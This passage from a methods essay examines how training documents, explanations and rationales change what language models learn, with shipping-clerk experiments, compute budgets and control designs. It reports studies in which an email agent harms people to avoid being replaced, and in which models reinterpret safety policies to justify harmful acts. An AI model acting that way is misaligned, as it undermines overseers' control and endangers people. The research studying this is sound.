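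Each cell comes from a single training run, so the intervals leave out the variation between runs and are probably too narrow. Li and colleagues used four seeds, so their result is better evidence about Llama itself. The replication is more useful for judging whether other models behave the same way, and it suggests that a developer could not count on them to do so. Even the clear interactions don't prove that models use the "because". Training a model to answer as a cheese-loving Llama might bring out everything the documents contain about Llama, including its politics, whether or not they connect its politics to its taste in cheese.

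### A shipping clerk with two possible motives

Another drawback of cheese as a subject is that every model starts with associations between cheddar, prices and America, and these differ from one model to the next. Baines and colleagues invented a shipping world, Dispatch, partly to avoid this. Under the Coin motive, the clerk gives each trading run to the crew with the lowest total quote. Under the Charter motive, the clerk first rules out crews that lack the skill or speciality for the run or have already made three runs that week, then picks the remaining crew with the fewest runs that year. Ties go to the crew that has waited longest since its last run, then to the one with the most deferrals that quarter, and then to the one with the lower registry rank.

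One of the printed demonstrations shows how the two motives can agree. A run needs three sailors for five days, has difficulty 4 and requires knowledge of tides. A crew named Kest has skill 5 and charges 40 coins to mobilise, 20 per sailor per day and 65 for the speciality, for a total of 405. The next cheapest crew, Uvara, would cost 510. Kest is also the only crew with the necessary skill, so it is the right choice under either motive, and the model learns to reply with a single line assigning it the run. If Kest had charged 240 coins to mobilise, its total would have been 605. The Charter would still have favoured Kest, but a clerk looking for the lowest price would have chosen Uvara, so changing a few prices is enough to turn a training example into a test.

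Both sets of documents came from the same plans. A planning model, GPT-5.6 Terra, chose a title, an audience and a summary for each document, working across 36 subject areas and 68 formats such as memos, audit reports and newspaper articles. According to Baines and colleagues, it received only a 52-word description of the background common to both motives. A writing model then used each plan twice, once with the Charter rules and once with the Coin rule. This should prevent one set from having livelier titles or a more expert audience than the other. However, the blinding may have been incomplete, because the sample planning prompt in the paper's appendix includes a Charter rule as the document's assigned focus.

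A judge model checked every document, and about 80 per cent passed. This left 47,633 Charter documents and 46,528 Coin documents, with about 47.5 million tokens in each set. Neither set mentions the rival motive to reject it. Some asymmetry remained, since the Charter is a procedure with many parts and the Coin rule is a single comparison of prices.

The largest model in the experiment was GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters. Baines and colleagues trained it on each set four times, or about 190 million tokens, mixed with an equal amount of general text. The control model trained on twice as much general text and no documents. All three models then had the same general instruction training and the same 8,192 demonstrations. In the test, each model made 3,000 decisions in which Charter and Coin favour different crews.

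The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the Charter, then the percentage that chose the cheapest crew. The remaining answers chose another crew or were unreadable. The last two columns come from a variation in which 2 per cent of the demonstrations favoured one motive.

| Documents | Before demonstrations | All demonstrations ambiguous | 2% favour Coin | 2% favour Charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
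| Charter | 33 / 14 | 90 / 7 | 13 / 82 | 92 / 5 |
| Neutral | 16 / 7 | 37 / 55 | 5 / 92 | 77 / 9 |
| Coin | 19 / 30 | 5 / 92 | 0 / 62 | 38 / 46 |

After ambiguous demonstrations, the model with Charter documents followed the Charter 90 per cent of the time. The model with Coin documents took the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time and followed the Charter 5 per cent of the time, so S is 90 − 5 = 85 points. The neutral model followed the Charter 37 per cent of the time, so the Charter documents raised that rate by 53 points and the Coin documents lowered it by 32.

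Dispatch also supplies the four numbers for a complete interaction:

I = 90 − 37 − 33 + 16 = 36 points.

The Charter documents therefore added 17 points before the demonstrations and 53 after them. Much of the 17 is uncertain, because before the demonstrations 26 per cent of the Charter model's answers and 57 per cent of the neutral model's were unreadable. If we count only readable answers, the interaction rises to about 46 points. The same calculation for Coin choices gives 92 − 55 − 30 + 7 = 14 points. The neutral model already took the cheapest crew more than half the time, so the Coin documents had less room to increase that share.

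Most cells come from one training run, but the neutral models allow a rough check on how much results vary by chance. Baines and colleagues trained four neutral versions of Gemma 3 27B, which differed in the amount of general text, and after ambiguous demonstrations these followed the Charter between 26 and 43 per cent of the time. A gap of 10 or 15 points between two single runs might therefore mean little, but chance variation can't explain a gap of 85 points. The pattern also held for Gemma 3 27B and the 12-billion-parameter version. The 4-billion version chose the cheapest crew about 80 per cent of the time, whatever text it had been trained on.

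This experiment shows that describing a motive can determine what ambiguous examples teach, but it doesn't show whether arguing for the motive helps. A Charter document gives the clerk's aim, which is to apply the Charter exactly, and often some of the rules that decide the test cases. Some documents also justify the rules. In one, a fictional auditor argues that if clerks could take account of berth distance, nobody could later re-run a decision and check that it was lawful. But there was no arm in which the model learned the rules without any such justification, so a clerk's rulebook might have worked just as well. About half of the documents also work through a case, and removing those cases weakens the effect.

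### A few examples that disagree

In the contaminated versions, 164 of the 8,192 demonstrations showed the clerk acting on the motive opposed to the documents. This cut Charter choices from 90 to 13 per cent in the model with Charter documents, and choices of the cheapest crew from 92 to 46 per cent in the model with Coin documents. The main text of the paper describes both as reversals, but the second model's preference only weakened, since it still chose the cheapest crew more often than the Charter's crew, by 46 to 38 per cent.

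With the same 164 Coin examples, the neutral model followed the Charter 5 per cent of the time, so the lead from the Charter documents had shrunk from 53 percentage points to 8. Increasing the Charter documents to a billion tokens raised Charter choices only to 17 per cent. The Coin documents kept more of their effect. With 164 Charter examples, the neutral model followed the Charter 77 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for the model with Coin documents.

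As with the dislike of editing files, an example on which the rival motives lead to different choices can have much of the effect of an explanation. Starting from neutral text, the Charter documents raised Charter choices from 37 to 90 per cent, and the 164 well-chosen examples raised them to 77. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, the largest dose of documents and the 164 examples each raised the rate from 22 to 65 per cent. In the 27-billion version, the examples did better, with 85 per cent against 75. The examples also require far less text. Each has at most about 1,200 tokens, so all 164 come to fewer than 200,000. The comparison favours the examples in one respect, though, because they showed the same task as the test, whereas the documents' effect had to carry over from prose to a decision.

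The model changed its conduct after training on the 164 exceptions but still endorsed the Charter in conversation. This looks like reciting a value without holding it, and one could argue that a model that had absorbed the Charter's reasons should have treated the exceptions as mistakes. But the other 8,028 demonstrations didn't show which motive should win, and the same motive won in all 164 that did. A learner that treats demonstrations as instructions from its employer would be right to change its conduct.

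To examine the change in more detail, Baines and colleagues set the Charter crew's price at various multiples of the cheapest quote. After ambiguous demonstrations, the Charter model followed the Charter at about the same rate however large the premium, but after contaminated ones, that rate fell steeply as the premium grew. The conflicting examples seem to have taught the model to weigh money against the rules, a less drastic change than forgetting them.

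The effect of the documents was more durable in another setting. Baines and colleagues repeated Li and colleagues' safety training, which is tested by making the model a company email agent that can cause harm to prevent its own replacement. They replaced some of the good fine-tuning responses with ones that contradict the spec. Replacing 2 per cent raised Qwen2.5-32B's rate of harmful behaviour from 44 to 65 per cent without documents and from 6 to 31 per cent with them, so the documents' advantage went from 38 points to 34. When the contradicting responses made up 20 per cent, however, the model with documents reached 67 per cent, the same rate as before any of this training.

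The contrast with Dispatch may be due to how closely the training examples resembled the test. In the safety experiment, the contradicting responses were short conversations and the test was a long task with tools, so those responses did not show the model what to do in the test. In Dispatch, the conflicting examples were of the test task itself.

### Explaining an example away

The Dispatch documents did not explain why a good clerk might sometimes take the cheapest crew. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried supplying this kind of explanation before fine-tuning. They wanted to fine-tune a model on harmful advice about money, medicine and extreme sports without making it harmful in general. They first trained it on documents about a quarantine mode, named by a newly invented token. According to the documents, AIs in this mode give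 unsafe answers so that researchers can study them, and behave normally everywhere else. The system prompt placed the model in quarantine mode during fine-tuning but not during the test.

Documents explaining the harmful examples greatly changed what Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, learned from them. The model gave risky advice in 49 per cent of new cases without the documents and in 21 per cent with them. Misaligned behaviour on a range of broader tests fell from 41 to 17 per cent. Both versions had the same examples and nearly the same system prompts. Documents that focused on other kinds of misconduct, such as deception or helping a malicious user, also reduced the harm, so the model had apparently learned something more general than a list of what AIs do in quarantine.

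This experiment compares training with documents to training without them, so it lacks the main advantage of a swap. The model with the explanation also trained on 600 million extra tokens, half of them general text, and had a new token in its vocabulary. A true swap would give a second model equally long documents that attribute the same unsafe answers to something else, such as what the AI is really like. If the second model became harmful everywhere, the explanation would be the likely cause.

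The result also did not carry over robustly to models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters from the same family, and prompts that resembled those used in fine-tuning brought back some of the misbehaviour even without the token. A much simpler method worked at least as well. O'Brien and colleagues attached to the training examples a system prompt that plainly described an assistant giving dangerous advice, then removed it for the test. The model gave less risky advice than it did after training on the documents, and did about equally well on the broader tests. This makes the documents hard for a developer to justify, but it is further evidence that explaining why an answer is bad can change what a model learns from it.

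### When the model learns from rewards

Baines and colleagues also replaced the Dispatch demonstrations with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for correct assignments. The cases were still ambiguous, so a model earned the same reward whichever motive it followed. They used Gemma 4 26B-A4B for this because they needed a model that could reason before answering. They trained the base model on documents, then added the resulting weight changes to the public version, which had already learned to converse and reason.

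With supervised demonstrations, the model with Charter documents followed the Charter 40 per cent of the time and the neutral model 20 per cent. These figures come from the full results, but the main text reports a difference of 34 points. When the models learned from rewards without reasoning first, the difference was 8 points, and every model chose the cheapest crew in a small majority of cases. The documents therefore had much less influence on what the models learned from the ambiguous cases. Even the 8 points are hard to interpret, because the Charter model had trained on 190 million tokens of documents, while the neutral model's midtraining used only 50 million.

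A possible explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever strategy already earns rewards. Comparing total prices may be easier for this model than applying several rules in order. If so, it would succeed more often when it happened to compare prices, and training would reinforce that strategy regardless of the motive in the documents. Supervised fine-tuning does not favour the strategy the model executes best, because it always provides the correct answer to copy. Baines and colleagues did not test this explanation. An experimenter could do so by making the two strategies equally difficult for the model before training.

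When the model was allowed to reason first, the Charter documents gave it a moderate lead before any reinforcement learning, and that lead had fallen slightly after 256 steps of training. Its written reasoning often used the Charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes in exact phrases it could only have learned from the documents, and then chose the cheapest one. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. Better teaching of the Charter might restore the effect if the model had forgotten the rules, but if it was ignoring them, the reasons it had learned no longer determined its choices.

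## How should the extra tokens and compute of explanations be counted?

In the shipping experiment, 164 conflicting examples undid most of the effect of 190 million tokens of documents. How much the two datasets differed in size depends on what one counts. Baines and colleagues variously put the 164 examples at 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000 tokens. Only about 2 per cent of each demonstration is the clerk's reply. If the training signal came from the replies alone, the model learned to produce only about 3,600 tokens even by the largest figure, whereas it learned to predict every token of the documents. Adding an explanation to a response causes the same problem on a smaller scale, because it greatly increases some counts and leaves others unchanged.

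### Five budgets

An experimenter can hold any of five quantities equal between arms. The simplest is the number of examples. Trained tokens are those the model learns to produce, which in supervised fine-tuning usually means the response without the prompt. Processed tokens also include the prompt. Optimiser steps are updates to the model's weights, each computed from one batch of text. The generation budget is what the experimenter spends on a stronger model that writes and checks the data.

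Training compute depends on processed tokens. The usual approximation is

compute ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of processed tokens. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two arithmetic operations while the model reads the text, and in about four more while the training program works out how to adjust the weights. A prompt therefore costs as much per token as a response, even if the model never learns to produce it.

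Suppose the warehouse dataset has 10,000 examples, each with a 300-token prompt and a 40-token action. A second version adds a 160-token explanation to every response. The table is for one pass through the data, with the stronger model writing every response and the experimenter discarding none.

| Budget | Bare examples | With explanations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
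| Trained tokens | 0.4 million | 2.0 million | 5 |
| Processed tokens | 3.4 million | 5.0 million | 1.47 |
| Steps, at 32 examples per batch | 313 | 313 | 1 |
| Steps, at 262,144 tokens per batch | 13 | 19 | 1.47 |
| Tokens from the stronger model | 0.4 million | 2.0 million | 5 |

For a model with 8 billion parameters, compute rises from about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ to 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. A paper could report that these two datasets have "the same number of examples" or that one has "five times the training text" of the other.

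Steps appear twice because some training programs fill each batch with a fixed number of examples, while others pack texts end to end until they reach a fixed number of tokens. Baines and colleagues used batches of 262,144 tokens for some of their midtraining. With packing, the explained arm gets nearly 50% more updates, and a learning rate that rises and falls over the run changes differently in each arm.

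The generation budget is the easiest to overlook because the finished dataset doesn't show it. For the two shipping motives, language models wrote 117,501 documents and rewrote each once, which comes to about two and a half for every one that Baines and colleagues kept. The demonstrations needed almost no model generation by comparison, because Claude Fable 5 wrote 100 templates and a program filled them in.

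### The control arm that each budget calls for

The simplest control keeps the number of examples equal by using the same 10,000 examples without their explanations. This suits a developer deciding whether to annotate an existing dataset. But the arm with explanations trains on five times as many tokens, so a gain could come from the extra practice at writing careful prose about warehouses.

To equalise trained tokens, the experimenter could give the bare arm 50,000 examples. It would then process 17 million tokens, 3.4 times as many as the explained arm, and learn from 40,000 situations that the explained arm never saw. Some of those situations might distinguish honesty from its rivals, as the corrected typing error does, so this control favours the bare arm. If the explained arm still does better, its advantage is unlikely to come from training volume, but if it does worse, the bare arm's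 extra situations may be the reason.

Five passes over the original 10,000 bare examples would also equalise trained tokens, without adding new situations. The bias would then probably run the other way, favouring the explained arm because the bare arm may overfit. By the fifth pass, a model may have little left to learn from a 40-token action except its exact wording, and memorising that wording could make it perform worse in new situations. An experimenter who uses this control should test the bare arm after every pass, select the best pass using scenarios outside the final test, and compare the explained arm with the bare arm at that pass.

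Matching compute requires a smaller adjustment, to about 14,700 bare examples, or roughly a pass and a half through the data. The bare arm still trains on far fewer response tokens, 0.59 million against 2 million. This comparison is sensible for someone paying for processor time, but it doesn't separate the effect of reasons from the effect of training on long responses.

Placebo text, which is as long as the explanation but gives no reason for the action, comes closest to what Δ requires. With 160 tokens of it in each response, the two arms match in examples, trained tokens, processed tokens and steps. The remaining bias comes from the placebo itself, because any text has some effect on the model. The neutral sentence that de la Fuente and Conmy added to their maths solutions changed the model's behaviour a good deal. Li and colleagues use a related solution, length-matched specs that replace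 one kind of detail with another.

Giving both arms the same generation budget can mean that their examples no longer show matching behaviour. The money saved on explanations could be spent on using a stronger model to sample several actions for each bare example and keeping the best. The bare examples would then show better actions than the explained ones. A developer with a fixed budget needs to know which dataset gives better results for the same money, but this comparison would no longer estimate the effect of including reasons.

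Conversations and documents are even harder to match because the model learns to produce a different share of the text in each. It learns to produce every token in a million tokens of documents, but only about 20,000 in a million tokens of shipping demonstrations where replies make up 2 per cent of the text. The method of updating can also differ. Baines and colleagues adjusted all of a model's weights when training it on documents, but for demonstrations they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which compares documents with instruction-tuning data, acknowledges that the compute needed for full fine-tuning ruled out a clean comparison.

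### When the explanation crowds out the action

More text can also put explanations at a disadvantage. Training reduces the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts each token, and common training code averages the loss over all trained tokens in a batch. In the bare warehouse examples, the whole of that average comes from the action. With the explanation added, it becomes

L = 0.2 × L_action + 0.8 × L_reason,

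where L_action is the average loss on the 40 action tokens and L_reason the average on the 160 explanation tokens. The action's weight has fallen from 100 per cent to 20. An explained arm might do badly simply because it learned the action less thoroughly.

In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in tasks where the action is a short label, such as whether two questions mean the same thing. They collected 34 Chinese datasets and had a commercial model write a rationale for each training label. They fine-tuned Qwen models of several sizes in different ways and compared their accuracy on five kinds of task.

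Putting the rationale after the label made the models worse. When they answered directly, average accuracy fell from 73.4 to 68.1 per cent for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and from 91.4 to 89.9 per cent for the largest (32 billion). The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell most on the task with the longest rationales, from 89.5 to 77.3 per cent, and fell by 0.4 to 3.3 points on the other four tasks. One would expect this pattern if long rationales outweighed the labels in training.

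Calculating the two losses separately and then adding them was the only method that consistently beat training on labels alone. It raised the smallest model's average to 77.0 per cent and the largest model's to 91.8. When Shi and colleagues varied the weights, equal weights of 0.5 worked best. They also trained models with one kind of task left out at a time. With separate losses, rationales improved accuracy on the omitted task too, though the benefit was smaller for larger models. On a set of Chinese linguistics tasks, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 26.9 to 41.1 per cent, while the 7-billion-parameter model's rose only from 52.4 to 53.2.

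If Shi and colleagues had tested only the usual format, they would have concluded that rationales do harm. Researchers running a value experiment could make the same mistake, although declining to falsify a log is a very different task from labelling a sentence. Shi and colleagues' remedy uses more compute because it puts each input through the model twice, once with the label and once with the rationale. In the warehouse example, this would mean processing 340 + 460 = 800 tokens per example instead of 500, so the explained arm would use 2.35 times the compute of the bare one. Unless the label-only models also got a second pass, part of the published gain may come from extra training.

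Keeping one response and weighting its tokens restores the balance with less compute. If each action token counts four times as much as an explanation token, the action and the explanation each supply half of the loss. The action still supplies only half of what it does in the bare arm. Giving the average action loss and the average explanation loss a weight of 1 each does not fully solve this, because common optimisers such as AdamW scale each update by the recent size of the gradients, so the explanation term still takes up part of a step of roughly fixed size.

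The experimenter can check for dilution by measuring the loss on the action tokens alone, using held-out examples from the training distribution. If the final loss is higher in the explained arm, that arm has learned the action less well. This comparison is fair only when the action comes before the explanation, since an action is much easier to predict after a paragraph that argues for it. A placebo of equal length dilutes the action just as much, so it controls for dilution even if the experimenter doesn't change the loss weights.

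### Dose curves

Every control so far fixes one size for each dataset, but the result may depend on that size. To check this, the experimenter can train each arm on several amounts of data and plot a dose curve. The curves show how much bare data it takes to match a given amount of explained data, and the experimenter can count the difference in any of the budgets. If 2,000 explained warehouse examples do as well on held-out scenarios as 10,000 bare ones, the bare set uses five times as many examples and 3.4 times as many processed tokens, but the same number of trained tokens (0.4 million).

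Baines and colleagues measured curves of this kind for the shipping documents, and at most doses they also trained a control on neutral text. The table shows the percentage of decisions that followed the Charter after ambiguous demonstrations, first for the model trained on Charter documents and then for its control.

| Tokens | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 18 / 21 | – |
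| 5 million | 39 / 29 | 48 / 40 |
| 19 million | 49 / 18 | 46 / 32 |
| 50 million | 65 / 22 | 62 / 26 |
| 190 million | – | 75 / 43 |

An experimenter who had tried only a million tokens on the 12-billion-parameter model would have reported no effect, but at 50 million tokens the same documents gave a lead of 43 percentage points. In GLM-4.5-Air the result appears to level off, at 90 per cent with 190 million tokens and 89 per cent with a billion. The controls show no trend as the number of tokens increases.

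Each larger dose began with all the documents in the next smaller one and added more, so a lucky draw of unusually good documents could not produce a bump in the curve. However, the smallest doses had less variety as well as fewer tokens, because the Charter set did not include all 68 document formats until it reached 12.5 million tokens.

Curves also show that some tokens have more effect than others. When Baines and colleagues removed documents that worked through a case, 50 million tokens of pure description brought the 12-billion-parameter model to 37 per cent, whereas 5 million tokens of the ordinary mixture had brought it to 39. Single runs can't support a precise exchange rate, but these suggest that matching token counts may still leave a large difference in content. Kutasov and colleagues' comparison of a 3-million-token dataset with an 85-million-token one has the same problem,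 because the datasets differed in their scenarios as well as their size.

### The documents that the savings leave out

Li and colleagues tested their safety training on the email agent facing replacement, varying the fine-tuning set from 1,250 to 80,000 examples while keeping the spec documents fixed at 41 million tokens. Models trained on the documents first did better than models without them at every size. On Qwen2.5-32B, the documents let the model reach a comparable result with about 40 times fewer examples. On Qwen3-32B, the reduction was about 60-fold when the examples had no written reasoning and 10-fold when they did.

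The saving falls from 60-fold to 10-fold when the examples already contain reasoning, which would make sense if the documents and the reasoning were partly substitutes. The 60-fold figure deserves some caution. The whole curve covers a 64-fold range, so the figure must come from comparing its two ends, and Li and colleagues trained only one seed at each point.

These savings are measured in examples and leave out the 41 million document tokens. If the fine-tuning examples were as long as the explained warehouse examples, 500 tokens each, all 80,000 would come to 40 million tokens, slightly fewer than the documents alone. Replacing 78,750 examples with documents saves compute only if the examples average more than about 520 tokens. At the low end of the curve, a 10-fold reduction from 12,500 examples to 1,250 removes only 11,250 examples, which would have to average more than about 3,600 tokens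 for the documents to save compute.

A developer could fairly argue for using documents because good examples are expensive to write and check while documents are easy to produce in bulk, or because one midtrained model can serve as the starting point for many rounds of fine-tuning. But the curve would be evidence about the effect of explanations only if the experimenter compared it with one for models trained on 41 million tokens of documents containing only the rules.

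The curves also meet at high doses. On Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning eventually brought harmful behaviour close to zero with or without documents. Enough examples may make the documents unnecessary, but a test on which both arms score almost perfectly can't detect a remaining difference, which is why Li and colleagues call for harder tests. Comparisons are most useful at doses where neither arm scores near the top or bottom of the scale.

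### One instruction for a hundred examples

*Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable exchange rate from teaching language models to carry out small invented programs. In the first stage, a model trained on the source code of 100 functions, along with 30 worked executions of each. In the second stage, it trained on the code of new functions without any executions. The model was then given the name of one of the new functions and an input, and asked for the output. The prompt didn't include the code, so the model had to rely on what it had stored in its weights.

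After both stages, Qwen3-14B gave the right output 37 per cent of the time. After either stage alone, it gave few or no right outputs. For a new function, training on one piece of code worked about as well as training on up to 100 worked executions. Cook and colleagues also gave the first stage of training to the models that learned from executions, so the comparison at the second stage is fair.

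However, the first stage takes 3,000 executions before the model learns a single new function from code. If each later instruction saves 100 executions, the developer recovers those 3,000 only after 30 functions. Learning a function this way is also less reliable than placing its code in the prompt. Code states what to do but not why, so the ratio of executions to instructions applies to rules more than to explanations. Values can rarely be stated as exactly as Python code, and models learned less when Cook and colleagues replaced the code with equivalent English, although the gap was smaller for larger models.

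An experiment with ciphers helps to show that an instruction replaces fewer examples when the examples cover the possible cases well. GPT-4o models were trained on demonstrations, code, or both to use ciphers that shift letters along the alphabet. The demonstrations used some shifts much more often than others, and models that learned only from them did worse on the less common shifts. Models that learned only from code performed more consistently across all shifts, and training on both worked best.

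### Writing more before acting

Equal training budgets don't guarantee equal compute at test time. A model that learned to write 160 tokens of reasons before a 40-token action will probably do the same with a new request. This gives it 160 more tokens of computation before it acts than the model it is compared with. After 10,000 such requests, it would have written as many tokens of explanation as it was trained on, so a developer would soon pay more for explanations in use than in training.

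The extra writing can raise or lower the score. Cook and colleagues found that models executed stored programs more accurately when they wrote out the intermediate steps. In Shi and colleagues' language tasks, the models trained with separate losses did worse when they wrote a rationale first. The smallest model's score fell from 77.0 to 65.5 per cent, and the largest model's fell from 91.8 to 88.1. Longer answers gave the 7-billion-parameter model more chances to misread the text. Annotators who examined its errors found that in most of them it had misread the text and then reasoned logically to the wrong label.

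One remedy is to make both models act without reasoning first. In the warehouse, the test program could begin each response with "Log entry:" and record the time that follows. If the explained arm still does better, its training has changed how the model acts even when it doesn't write out its reasoning. A second test should give both models the same number of tokens to reason with, say 200, and then ask for the entry. An advantage that appears only in this second test depends on the model writing out its reasons. That advantage may still be worth having, but it requires extra tokens on every request.

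If the program enforced the token allowance by cutting off every response at 100 tokens, a model that writes 160 tokens of reasons would never reach its action, and the experimenter would mistake an unfinished answer for a failure of values. The program should instead end the deliberation at the limit, then ask the model for its action, and report unfinished answers separately. In Baines and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, the proportion of responses that hit the token limit fell as the reward rose, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from models learning to finish in time.

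## Do reasons help more than the same amount of other detail?

Two texts of equal length can differ greatly in how much guidance they give for cases outside the training set. Suppose the warehouse agent's response to the late check includes the reason "People who were not here rely on this log to learn what happened." This reason also counts against rounding down a warm temperature reading or omitting a failed sensor, and in favour of correcting a mistyped date, although the example covers none of these cases. If a model trained on the reason handles them better than one trained on placebo text, it may have learned to value what the log is for, or it may just have received guidance on more cases.

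### Is the extra information a confound?

On one view, a reason helps only because it settles more cases. If so, a developer could settle the same cases with rules. An experiment should therefore give both arms the same information before crediting any improvement to the reason.

The opposing view is that reasons work by implying how to handle unseen cases. On this view, those implications are a mediator, the statistical term for a step between a cause and its effect, and holding a mediator constant hides part of the effect. For example, a study of whether exercise lengthens life would underestimate the effect if it compared only people who were equally fit. Similarly, a reason without implications for other cases is hardly a reason, so giving the control arm those implications removes most of the effect to be measured.

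Both comparisons are useful. Matching the information shows whether a justification adds anything to the instructions that follow from it, while matching only the length shows whether a developer with room for 160 tokens should use them for a reason. An experimenter can rarely match both at once. Suppose 160 tokens of reasons settle 300 of 1,000 held-out scenarios, while 160 tokens of extra rules settle 120. Rules that settled the same 300 might take 500 tokens, so the arms would no longer match in length.

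Counting the scenarios that a text settles requires human readers. The experimenter gives them the text and a scenario and asks what the agent should do. If people who read the reasons and people who read the rules both reach the right answer, the two texts carry the same information about that scenario. If the model trained on reasons still does better than the model trained on rules in such scenarios, the reasons must have contributed something besides that information, perhaps by making the model less willing to set the rule aside under pressure. If it does better only where the rules leave the answer open, its advantage comes from covering more scenarios.

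The result also depends on whether the person writing the rules has seen the test. If so, they can add a rule for every scenario, which leaves the reasons little room to help. Otherwise the rules will miss some cases, as developers' rules do in practice. Researchers who regard covering those missed cases as the natural benefit of reasons should use a writer who has not seen the test.

### What to put in place of the reason

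The experimenter can replace the reason with several kinds of text. Each removes something different.

| Replacement | Example for the late check | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text | "The cold store has two doors and a loading bay on its north side." | Length |
| Shuffled words | "log here people rely were this not on who" | Much of the vocabulary |
| A reason from another example | "The driver needs the rota early so that he can arrange childcare." | The form of a reason |
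| A wrong reason | "Changing an entry later would mean extra paperwork." | An argument for the same action |
| Extra rules | "Never round a reading. Never omit a failed sensor. Mark every correction." | Instructions for other cases |

Irrelevant text and extra rules together allow a useful calculation. With Y standing, as before, for the score on held-out scenarios, the whole advantage over bare examples splits into three parts:

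Y(reason) − Y(bare) = [Y(reason) − Y(rules)] + [Y(rules) − Y(irrelevant)] + [Y(irrelevant) − Y(bare)]

If the four scores are 82, 79, 72 and 70 per cent, the differences between them are 3, 7 and 2 points. The 2 points come from extra text of any kind and the 7 from further instructions. Two people could accept all these scores and still disagree about how much the reason contributed. Someone who treats the information as a confound would credit the reason with 3 points, assuming that the rules settle the same cases, while someone who treats it as the mechanism would credit the reason with 10.

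Reasons borrowed from other examples can still state the value being taught. If every example in the dataset is about honesty, a reason taken from a refusal to write a false reference still recommends honesty when the experimenter attaches it to a refrigeration check. Both arms then state the value, and the swap tests whether a reason has to fit its own case. To remove the value as well, the experimenter has to borrow reasons from examples about something else, such as the driver's childcare. As in the reason-swap experiments, wrong reasons can also teach a lesson of their own and so make the right reasons look better than they are.

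### Words that turn up again in the test

An explanation may also help because it shares words with the test. Meinke and Evans (2023) developed several controls for this in *Tell, Don't Show*. They first fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat on conversations in which the assistant gave advice about broken objects but refused to give advice about injured body parts. They added plain statements to this training data, outside any conversation, that the assistant should answer questions about certain other body parts, which conflicted with the pattern in the conversations.

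Meinke and Evans measured how much the statements changed the log-odds that a response about those body parts would begin with "Sure" instead of "Sorry". The effect was real but very small, a shift of 0.58 (± 0.36) in the intended direction. Meinke and Evans describe this as equivalent to a rise from 1 to 3 per cent, but a shift of 0.58 raises a 1 per cent chance only to about 1.8 per cent.

In their second task, models learned to write short profiles of teachers from examples in which, say, 80 per cent of European teachers were male. Separate statements said that nearly all teachers in one country, such as Italy, were women. The examples included no teachers from that country. A model might become more likely to write "Female" after "Italy" just because the two words had appeared together, so Meinke and Evans changed the wording of the statements or the test so that the words no longer matched.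 The table shows how far the statements shifted the log-odds in each version.

| Version | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 | 1.46 |
| Test names the capital city instead of the country | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Statements name only cities, test names the country | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Statements avoid "male" and "female" | 0.35 | 1.06 |
| Profile gives the teacher's name before the gender | – | 0.87 |

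The effect shrank every time but never vanished, and Meinke and Evans conclude that matching words can't explain all of it. In the table, asking about the capital city removed about three quarters of the shift in Llama-2 7B, so matching words may explain a good deal. Part of that drop may have another cause, since the models had never written a profile from the name of a city.

A value experiment can use the same checks. If the explanation mentions logs, auditors and records, some test scenarios should avoid all three, as the telephone call about the pallet of fish does. But the statements about Italian teachers gave no reasons. They show that a model can act on information it has seen only in prose, which a list of rules would also provide.

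### Scrambled and borrowed reasons

Researchers have tested shuffled and borrowed reasons mostly on problems with definite answers. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) trained small models on questions, answers and rationales (written reasoning that supports the answer), then repeated the training with the words of each rationale in random order. When the rationale came after the answer, shuffling had almost no effect, and GPT-2 scored about 70 per cent on each task. When the rationale came before the answer, GPT-2 scored between 33 and 42 per cent. The suggested explanation is that a model that has to write the rationale first must learn to produce coherent text as well as correct answers.

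Reasons with their words shuffled are a poor control when they come before the action. The model learns to write nonsense and then act, so genuine reasons could do better only because the shuffled text harmed the control model. Shuffling is much safer when the reasons come after the action. If a model trained on intelligible reasons in that position did no better than one trained on shuffled reasons, the vocabulary alone would be enough to explain any benefit.

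Reasons borrowed from another example still have the form of real reasons. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) trained transformers from scratch on a formal solver's traces, which record step by step how it reached each solution. Models trained on traces unrelated to the accompanying problem performed about as well as those trained on correct traces. But *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a later study of grade-school mathematics, found that the accuracy of models trained on swapped traces fell sharply behind that of models trained on correct ones as problems required more operations.

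A value test of only easy scenarios might likewise miss the benefit of a fitting reason. In an easy scenario, such as entering the true time of one late check, the agent has a single consideration to weigh. In a harder one, it might have to weigh the supervisor's instruction, the auditor's need for the record and a colleague's medical privacy before making the same entry. An experimenter could rank scenarios by how many considerations the agent must combine, and test whether the gap between fitting and borrowed reasons widens as that number rises.

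### Five rules, with reasons or with subrules

Li and colleagues ran the most direct published comparison of reasons with extra rules. They wrote three specs with the same five core rules. One added reasons and another added subrules, and these two were about the same length. Each spec also had the same number of tokens in the documents made from it and in its fine-tuning data. The fine-tuning responses included written reasoning. They again used the test of the email agent facing replacement, and averaged the results over four seeds.

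Adding reasons and adding subrules both reduced harmful behaviour compared with the bare rules. A developer who tested only the bare rules and the version with reasons might therefore have credited the reasons with an improvement that subrules also produce. Li and colleagues then checked the models' reasoning for policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety policies to justify a harmful action. Training on the bare rules had introduced this fault. The table shows how often it occurred.

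| Spec | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules | 20% | 6% |
| Five rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Five rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

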